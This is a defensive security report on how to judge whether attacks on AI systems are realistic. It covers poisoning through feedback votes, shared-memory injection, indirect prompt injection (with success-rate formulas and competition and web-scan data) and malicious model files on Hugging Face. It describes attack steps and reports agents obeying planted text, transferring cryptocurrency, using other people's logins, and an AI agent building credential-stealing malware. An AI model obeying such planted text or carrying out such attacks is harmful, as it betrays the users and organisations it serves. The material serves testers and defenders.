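Many chatbots let users mark a reply as good or bad, and some providers later train on these votes. Unlike fine-tuning, voting can change the model that everyone uses. But it gives users less control, because they can vote only on what the model wrote.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. Training on votes makes upvoted replies more likely. The effect is largest when the model produces each statement about half the time, so the attacker looks for a prompt that gives that split. If the provider trains on enough of these votes, the model may start repeating the false statement to people who ask an ordinary question.

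The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, 10% of which came from the attacker. One false claim concerned an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% after, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question later users would ask. In a test with fake financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate, compared with 34% before any attack. The researchers concluded that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

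The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as the model wrote the flawed pattern in 60% of its solutions after training on the standard set with 10% malicious examples. This may be because the model could already produce the pattern, and training only had to make it more likely.

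Real users sometimes reward a model's bad behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged chat in which someone responded positively after getting a model to break its rules. But Hillel and colleagues did not send votes through a commercial provider's system, and they acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. To apply their result to a particular product, a tester would need to know whether the provider trains on votes, how many it accepts from one account and how it filters them. An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, but can't make a provider train on data it discards.

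### Memory that several people share

Shared memory gives an ordinary user a quicker way to influence other users, because changes to it take effect without retraining. An agent with long-term memory stores records of past work and retrieves the relevant ones for each new request. If all users share one store, a record from one user's session can shape the agent's answer to another user.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that exploits this design, and reports tests on agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In the medical case, the attacker asks questions about one patient and adds a false explanation that the patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent answers accordingly and saves the exchange. Over several queries,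 the attacker shortens the explanation until the stored question looks normal. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these records and follow their example, returning the wrong patient's data.

The 98.2% rate mentioned earlier for MINJA measures only how often the attack got a record into memory. The agent followed the malicious reasoning on another user's query 76.8% of the time.

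*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls MINJA's attacker model impractical because an attacker would need the victim's credentials to talk to the victim's agent. That objection is right for a personal assistant with separate memory for each user, but not for a hospital agent that serves all staff from one shared memory store. Dong and colleagues reply that attackers can hijack accounts even where memory is separate. That is true, but an attacker with a stolen account has more than ordinary user access, and the tester would have to show how the attacker got it.

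MINJA also succeeds much less often when the memory already contains legitimate records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medical attack with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from about 53% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment covered only one pair of patients and two small models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But a memory in regular use will usually contain legitimate records, so testers who start with an empty one are likely to overstate the danger.

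Later attacks are designed to avoid some of MINJA's requirements. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that MINJA needs separate malicious text for each question it targets, and proposes an attack whose stored text stays dormant until a query contains a trigger. The attacker still works only through conversation, but depends on another user's query containing the trigger.

In a group chat, one member's messages may affect what the agent does for another, even when the agent doesn't search its memory. Patlan and colleagues showed this with two real agents, Continua and ElizaOS, on a Discord server they controlled. One user gave the agent what looked like a general policy for the group, and the agent later applied it while serving someone else. Continua put the attacker's link into another user's reminder, although the researchers first had to get around its safeguards. ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency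 to another user's account. Defenses that separate instructions from retrieved documents don't address this well, because every member of the group is allowed to give instructions. The attacker must be a member, which is easy in an open community and much harder in a company's private workspace.

Where users share memory, comparing runs with and without the attack may not be enough to show that the attack caused an error, because harmless records can cause errors too. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user gave an agent a reasonable instruction, such as to treat "last year" as the past 12 months, and another user then asked a related question. All the later tasks succeeded when the earlier instruction was absent. With it in the shared store or conversation, the result changed in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose instructions that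 could cause trouble, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in practice, but they do show that a wrong answer after an attack may come from the sharing itself rather than the malicious content. A tester can check this by repeating the test with a harmless record in place of the malicious one.

Shared memory can also expose one user's information to an agent working for another. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that the agent needed, its search returned someone else's login. They break the probability of harm into three parts:

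P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use)

Exposure means another person's login reaches the agent's prompt, use means the agent acts with that login, and change means the person's account ends up different. The formula holds in the test environment because the agent can get the login only from its prompt and can change the account only by using the login.

The middle term, the chance that the agent uses an exposed login, was usually small. With logins retrieved from the store in the normal way, DeepSeek's model used another person's login in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. The researchers then removed the user's own login for an app and presented one belonging to someone else as the user's record. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15. Exposure was certain in this test, so the probability of harm was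 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or about 43%. Naming the owner before or inside the line that held each login prevented nearly all misuse. Naming the owner in a tag after the login helped only some models, and Claude Sonnet 5 still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs. Only a separate store for each user removed the exposure. The study didn't test malicious users, who might do more damage by deliberately asking the agent to reveal or use other people's logins, so that would need a separate test.

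Sharing memory across users is useful because an agent can learn from one person's task how to do another's. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system that shares useful experience across users while keeping personal preferences separate, and calls for consent and safeguards against accidental sharing. Testers should use at least two accounts to check that this kind of separation works. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service whose rules barred low-trust agents from reading the memories of other groups of agents. But one way of fetching a memory checked only that the request came from the same customer organization, so a low-trust agent could read the memory if it had the identifier. After the developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

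## When is content planted by an outsider a realistic path?

Indirect prompt injection is easy to attempt, because the attacker doesn't need an account on the AI system, only a place to leave text that the system will read. However, most tests start with the attacker's text already in the model's input. To claim that the path is feasible, a tester also has to show how the text would get there and whether the deployed system would let the model act on it.

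### Four conditions in one run

For the attack to succeed, four conditions have to hold in the same run, meaning one task that the agent carries out from start to finish:

1. The attacker has written text somewhere that the task could lead the agent.
2. The agent fetches that content, and the text reaches the model.
3. The model follows the text.
4. The system permits the action that the model then attempts.

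If W, R, F and A stand for written, read, followed and allowed, the chance of success in one run is:

P(success) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(F | W, R) × P(A | W, R, F)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first counts only the runs in which the earlier conditions held.

An invented example shows how much the first two factors matter. Suppose an agent searches the web for products and can place orders, and an attacker wants it to buy from a fraudulent shop. The attacker has planted text on pages relevant to 5% of the agent's tasks, and the agent opens such a page in half of those tasks. The model follows the text in 2% of the cases where the agent opens the page, and the system allows a fifth of the orders the model then attempts. Suppose instead that the attacker can email the text to an assistant that has the same model and permissions and reads all its incoming mail.

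| Condition | Text on a web page | Email to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Written where the task could lead | 0.05 | About 1 |
| Fetched and passed to the model | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Followed by the model | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Allowed by the system | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.004, or 1 in 250 |

In a million runs, the attacker could expect 100 successes through web pages and 4,000 through email. The difference comes entirely from how often the planted text reaches the model. If a tester reports only that the model follows planted text 2% of the time, the owner can't tell which case applies to the system.

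The number of runs matters too. At the same success rate, a provider whose agents handle a million such tasks a day could expect the web attack to succeed 100 times a day, while a company that runs 1,000 tasks a year could expect it to succeed once in ten years. The rate therefore supports the claim that some of the provider's customers will be harmed, but not that an attacker could readily harm this particular company.

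Planted content is almost certain to reach a system whose job is to read whatever arrives, such as email, support tickets or public bug reports. Delivery can also be almost certain when the attacker can trigger the lookup, as the outsider does by setting off an alert in the security assistant example. An attacker who puts up a web page and waits is much less likely to reach the system.

### When multiplying is legitimate

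The formula is correct whenever each factor is conditional as written. Testers make errors when they take the factors from different sources and multiply them as if they were independent.

Multiplying rates averaged over several agents can misstate how often an attack would succeed. Suppose a company has two agents that each handle half of its runs, and every run contains planted text. On average, the model follows the text in 2% of runs and the system would permit the harmful action in 20%, which multiply to 0.4%. If one agent follows the text 4% of the time and has permission 40% of the time, while the other never follows it and never has permission, the true rate is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the agent that follows the text never has permission, and the other has it 40% of the time, the true rate is zero.

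Attackers can also make the fourth condition easier to meet by choosing an action the agent already has to take. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this at Amazon with 90 cases in which the attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor, a buyer or a contributor to a software project. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer claims in the evidence that the right amount is $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the claim, it uses the right tool to make the refund it was supposed to make, but for the wrong amount.

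Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defense and 15.4% with a defense that checked the agent's tool calls against a policy. The policy helped little because the attacks mostly used tools that the task required. A tester who estimated the fourth factor from the share of possible actions that the policy blocks would have badly underestimated the danger. The planted text also didn't have to look like a command. A defense that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks that stated a goal to 2.4%, but attacks that made false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

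The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study know the publicly visible workings of the environment but not which task the user will give, so they can't ensure that a run reaches the decision they want to corrupt. The researchers paired each attack with a task that does reach it, and they state that they measured success given that match. To turn the 17.0% into a rate per run, a tester would need to know how often real tasks involve consulting the attacker's content for that kind of decision.

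Multiplication raises a different problem when the attacker tries repeatedly. The expected number of successes in a million runs is 100 whether or not the runs are independent, but the chance of at least one success does depend on independence. With independent attempts, an attack that works with probability *p* succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks on this model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower probably because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts.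 An attacker who has failed many times against one assistant is therefore probably facing a resistant target, and the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

### How often models follow planted text

The largest body of evidence on the third condition comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

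Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to write, such as a message field, a code comment or an advertisement on a page. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a marketing email, trying to make the assistant mark another message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

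By design, the planted text was always in place and the agent always read it, so the first two conditions were always met. The scenarios also gave the agent the means to carry out the harmful action, so the rates don't measure how often a real deployment would have blocked it.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, including which tools it had used. They also knew which action they had to cause, down to the details of the tool call. To attack the email assistant in real life, someone would first have to learn that the deadline message existed and how the system identified it. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some normally run alongside their models.

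For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. That description is fair given what participants knew, but a tester could misread it as a ceiling on what a skilled attacker could achieve. The rates count every distinct attempt, including rough drafts and beginners' work. A real attacker can test many texts and plant only the best one, as the attackers in Hofer and colleagues' study could do with an ordinary account.

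The researchers' later tests show how much this selection matters. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and reran them on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 53% worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 were especially effective on the other models, working between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attack that had worked once often failed when the researchers repeated it on the same model, so a single success doesn't prove that an attack is reliable.

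The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final reply, which gives the reported 8.5%. An attacker who wants an irreversible payment may not care whether the user finds out afterwards. Without that requirement, the attack would have succeeded about twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would have succeeded about four times as often against Claude Opus 4.5, where only about 24% of harmful actions also passed the check, but still in only about 2% of attempts.

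A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The agent had only one turn to respond, although it could call several tools during that turn. The results therefore don't cover attackers who read the agent's answer and write again, or who build trust over several ordinary messages before asking for anything. They also don't cover instructions that enter an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on closed models and found that the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. A model that does well in a single-turn competition may therefore not be the safest choice for an assistant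 that corresponds with strangers.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal test that came closer to that situation. People were invited to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was instructed never to follow emailed requests to reveal credentials or run commands. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. Attackers could easily get their messages to the assistant, so the defense had to come from the model and its instructions.

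The result would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence if the 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, but they came from people of very different skill. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once, and expects weaker models to do worse. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, reads the result as a sign that training against these attacks is working, but still advises against deploying a system where one injection could do irreversible damage. The number of emails also led Google to suspend the assistant's account, and an attacker who needs thousands of emails might trigger the same suspension.

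Newer models are still vulnerable to planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Attacks hidden in content that agents process succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models at average rates between 2.94% and 3.77%. Attacks sent directly in chat succeeded against one of the models, Sol, about 0.05% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, so their ratio isn't exact, but a tester can't use a model's resistance to hostile users as evidence that it will resist hostile documents.

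### What people have planted on the web

Competitions measure what motivated people can do to a model under favorable conditions, while web scans measure what people have actually planted. A scan can support up to three claims: that the text is present, that someone planted it with malicious intent, and that it works. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as real injections, so counting matches without reading them would have given about double the true number. The other matches were harmless text such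 as tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

In the Common Crawl data, the confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million addresses, far below the 5% in the invented example. Neither figure applies to every attacker, because agents don't choose pages at random and an attacker with a particular target doesn't place text at random. The low figure is a useful check on claims about an agent that browses widely and that nobody is targeting. It is also a minimum, since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, text in images, most other languages and pages that a site shows only to AI agents.

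Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data, and people who supplied content such as job advertisements had placed 18%. Comments and other contributions from visitors made up less than 2%, or 220 cases. Site operators are still outsiders to the company that deploys the agent, but they control their own pages. These figures offer much less support for a tester's threat model that depends on a stranger getting text onto somebody else's trusted site.

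Intent is harder to establish. The most common aim, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce garbage such as random numbers. In 4,093 cases the aim was to protect personal data or copyrighted work, and in 3,096 it was to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. In 1,521 it was to promote a product, source or person, and in only 13 it was to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Some cases belong to more than one group.

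Khodayari and Acharya classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to an unwanted data collector may see it as self-defense. The distinction has limited value for the company whose agent reads the page, since the text could ruin a summary either way, but it matters more for the threat model. Someone who wants to steal from a particular company has a reason to adapt the text to its agent, while a site owner who wants to keep bots away does not.

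To find out whether the text worked, the researchers took 100 different injections and had 13 models summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received four versions of each page, for a total of 5,200 runs. With plain text, models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time overall, and small models followed it 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, the overall rate fell to 1.1% for the page's HTML and for a structured snapshot of the page, and to 0.2% for the raw server response. The researchers suggest that structure gives models clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers, while plain text makes it look like part of the article.

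Some of that apparent resistance came from failed runs. The longer versions exceeded what some models could take in, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors. Excluding those runs raises the rates to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the rate for plain text. But small models, which were the easiest to manipulate, also had the most trouble with long pages, so the comparison probably makes structured pages look somewhat safer than they are.

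The version of the page that the model receives also affects whether the planted text reaches it. Just over half of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical details that a server sends with a page. If an agent passes only the page's visible text to its model, it drops the headers, and the attack fails at the second condition even though the agent visited the page. Text that does get through is more likely to work because the processing has removed clues about where it was placed. Testers therefore need to process pages the same way the deployed agent does.

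Following an instruction in this experiment could be as minor as switching to German. The models had no tools to misuse, so the rates are not evidence about the fourth condition. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output doesn't prove that the attack failed.

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a report on its scan of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent behind each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and helpful guidance on how to summarize a page. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never stops loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual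 site owners. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count for it, so the increase could represent very few pages. Google expects the scale and sophistication of these attacks to grow, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to lower their costs. Both scans relied on an archive that excludes private email, pages behind a login, and most social media, so they can't show how common the attack is in email, where delivery is easiest.

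### From planted text to actual harm

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, it examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The companies had put these prompts behind links and buttons, many of which offered to summarize a page with AI. When a user clicks one, the user's assistant opens with the prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

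This path differs from an ordinary web injection on each condition. The company can easily write the link, but a person has to click it. The text then arrives as if the user had typed it, so a defense that separates the user's instructions from outside content may not recognize it as outside content. Many assistants also permit the action, since their memory is meant for saving preferences. If the attack works, it may affect many later conversations, so a success rate per run would understate the harm.

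Microsoft has strong evidence that such prompts exist, and their wording makes their purpose plain. All of the cases came from real businesses promoting themselves, not from criminals. But the 50 prompts are only attempts. Microsoft reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own assistant, Copilot. To claim a penetration, a tester would have to show that the entry reached the assistant's memory and then changed a recommendation that should have been impartial.

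Later reports describe people with worse intentions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for this kind of attack. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. These discoveries make it reasonable for a threat model to include a criminal who plants text, and email is the easiest channel for delivering it. However, finding a malicious email doesn't establish that an assistant obeyed it.

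An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, comes closer to a complete path. Cline used an AI agent to sort problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes a weakness that security researcher Adnan Khan found in this setup. Any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a report. The agent read the report's title and had permission to run commands and change files. An attacker could plant an instruction in the title that made the agent install outside software, then use storage the agent shared with Cline's release system to reach the credentials for publishing new versions.

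Here the first two conditions were close to certain, and the broad permissions made the fourth easy to meet. On February 17, 2026, someone used a valid publishing credential to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which installed the AI agent OpenClaw without users' consent. The release was available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the credential. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code.

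The unauthorized release is certain, but its connection to planted text is less certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" used prompt injection to obtain the credentials, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. Khan's finding shows that the path existed, and the release shows that somebody obtained the credential it led to. Establishing that the intruder took this path would require records that connect a particular problem report to the agent's actions and the stolen credential.

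## When can an attacker realistically change the model itself?

The intruder in the Cline incident altered a program that other people then installed. Attackers can try the same thing with a model, because a company that runs its own model usually starts from files someone else published. They can also interfere earlier by altering a developer's training data. Replacing the files lets an attacker choose exactly what the victim loads. Altering training data gives the attacker less control, because the finished model may not pick up the intended behavior.

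A company that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't load any model files, so a tester who claims an attacker could swap the model has to show a way into the provider's systems.

### Three ways to get a bad model to a victim

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, is the largest public model repository. An attacker could break into a repository there that the victim already trusts, publish a look-alike, or take over an abandoned name.

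An attacker who breaks into a trusted repository is in the best position, since the victim may fetch files the attacker has altered as part of a routine update. This position is also the hardest to reach. An intruder got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications.

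An attacker might also impersonate a service that repository owners trust. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let them pose as a bot that converts models to a safer file format. An attacker posing as the bot could have proposed changes to any repository that trusted it and replaced the owner's model. The demonstration is evidence that this path existed, but not that anyone used it.

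Publishing a look-alike requires only an account. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attacker had copied the original's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on the site, with more than 200,000 listed downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and a suspicion that someone had inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the attacker reached, and anyone who downloaded the script also had to run it to be infected.

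Another set of fakes appeared in October. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular contained no neural network. Even a brief trial would expose a fake like that, so it threatens people who run downloads casually more than a company that tests a model before deploying it.

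An attacker can take over an abandoned publisher name only if the platform lets someone else register it after the publisher deletes or renames its account. Any program that still fetches models by that name will then receive the attacker's files. A tester has to show that the name is available and that the deployed system still uses it.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Anyone can publish a model with a name similar to a famous one, but that doesn't let them change the famous one.

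### Code, templates and weights

Attackers can also put code in a model's files. Some files can run code as soon as a program opens them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that used one such format, Python's pickle, and that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. A repository may also include its own Python files, which some unusual model designs need. Hugging Face's software is supposed to refuse this code unless the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

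The security company JFrog reported a case on November 24, 2026 that used both methods. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published files presented as a tuned Llama model. The files contained a program that collected passwords and keys from any machine that ran it and uploaded them to the attacker's repository. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the model. The program first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

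The test run on the agent's machine confirmed that the program worked, but a deployer with current software and ordinary settings would have been hard to compromise this way. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked the kind of pickle file used in this attack, and the custom code needed the user's permission. A tester who wants to cite this case as evidence that a particular company is vulnerable should check which software versions the company runs and whether its engineers routinely turn on trust_remote_code.

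Code that runs on loading gives the attacker some control over a computer. They might use it to alter the AI system's behavior, but the program in JFrog's case collected credentials. A tester who demonstrates only credential theft has found a serious breach but still has to show how the AI system would violate its operational objective.

Altering a chat template changes a model's behavior more directly. A chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker who edits it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, without changing the weights.

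*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports real attacks of this kind. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 identified five malicious ones from two accounts. All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

An account called timdedid published three poisoned models on Hugging Face. When a user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the model's chat template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model was part of an agent with permission to run commands and obeyed the instruction. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that the researcher could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

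The other account, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of each file. Software that loads GGUF files never reads that part, so the program did nothing by itself. Mir2k later edited the templates so that each model would begin every reply with a command that unpacks and starts the program. To break into a user's computer, Mir2k still needed the user to copy the command and run it.

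None of these reports describes weights secretly altered to make a model misbehave. An attacker who controls a repository could upload such weights, and they would be harder to spot than a strange command in a template. Comparing the file with a known good copy would reveal a change but not its effect, and ordinary tests would miss a backdoor unless they included its trigger. The absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. But a tester can't cite the malicious templates as proof that attackers are distributing altered weights.

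The file format also affects which attacks are possible. Safetensors, an alternative to pickle, stores only data, and its loader rejects a file with extra material at the end. A company that accepts only Safetensors files therefore blocks two of these methods. But as Düzgün points out, models in that format keep their chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can edit in the same way.

### What has to be true on the deployer's side

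Whether a bad model reaches a deployed system depends on how the deployer obtains and loads its models. The table compares four practices with the three ways of supplying a bad model.

| Deployer's practice | Break-in at a trusted repository | Look-alike | Abandoned name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads only from approved publishers | Doesn't help | Blocks it unless someone approves the fake | Doesn't help while the name is still approved |
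| Pins an exact version that someone has reviewed | Blocks later changes | Helps only if the review exposes the fake | Blocks it, because the new owner can't supply that version |
| Checks signatures against the publisher's known key | Blocks it unless the attacker can also sign | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the attacker has the old key |
| Refuses custom code | Blocks that code but not altered weights or templates | Same | Same |

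Pinning means telling the software to fetch one particular version of a repository, identified by a code calculated from its contents, instead of the newest version. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account behind the two Mir2k models uploaded them on November 22 and 24 and changed their templates on November 26. A company that had pinned the earlier versions would have kept the harmless templates, but the pinned files would still have contained the hidden program. Pinning preserves whatever version the deployer chose, so its value depends on how well the deployer reviewed that version first.

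A signature confirms who approved a set of files. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, and signs it with a private key. The deployer uses the matching public key to check that the private key's holder approved exactly these files. The check protects against someone who can write to the repository but can't use the private key. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. The deployer also has to know whose key to expect, since anyone can sign a look-alike model with their own key.

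Testers need to confirm that these controls work in the version that the company runs. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository but loaded the code in a later step, which could pick up files that the check had missed. Custom code could therefore run without the user's permission.

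The flaws differed in what they required of the attacker. One required only that the victim load a repository the attacker had prepared. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), a security advisory, covers three more variants. Two required the victim to name the attacker's repository as a source of custom code, and the third required the attacker's code to already be in the victim's local copy of the model.

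Another flaw depended on timing. The library fetched a repository's configuration file, checked it, and then fetched everything else in a separate request. An attacker who controlled the repository could change the configuration between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. Hitting one chosen victim this way would be very difficult, but Zaban and Shani suggest that an attacker could repeatedly switch a popular repository's configuration back and forth, so that some downloads would happen to fall in the gap.

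The odds depend on the repository's popularity. Suppose 100,000 people who don't have the files yet download them each day, spread evenly. That is about 1.16 downloads per second, so each change would catch 1.16 × 0.3, or about 0.35 downloads on average, and the attacker would need about three changes to catch one. At 1,000 downloads a day, it would take about 290. Anyone who started a download while the altered configuration was in place would see an error about custom code, so hundreds of changes might well attract attention. Pinning a version removes this path.

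Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, before Zafran published its research on July 27, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates that version to May 1. A tester can now claim these paths only against a company that still runs an older version. Zafran also found a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. A user who had agreed to run a repository's code could receive newer code than the version the library had checked. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway.

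### Five malicious repositories in three million

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. The scan is good evidence that the kinds of attack it looked for were rare on Hugging Face that day. A company that picks established publishers was unlikely to encounter one, especially because the malicious models targeted people looking for "uncensored" versions of popular models. However, the count is not a general measure of the danger, for several reasons.

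The count covers a single day. Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier and the fake Privacy Filter in May, so it could not include them. An attacker may still have achieved a lot by reaching victims for 18 hours before losing the repository.

The scan also couldn't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. It examined 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup, and the tool that Düzgün released with the findings checks templates and hidden material at the end of GGUF files. The scan didn't cover companies' private repositories or other public sites either. In a German report, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found that on November 29, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, an exact copy of one of the malicious files was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site.

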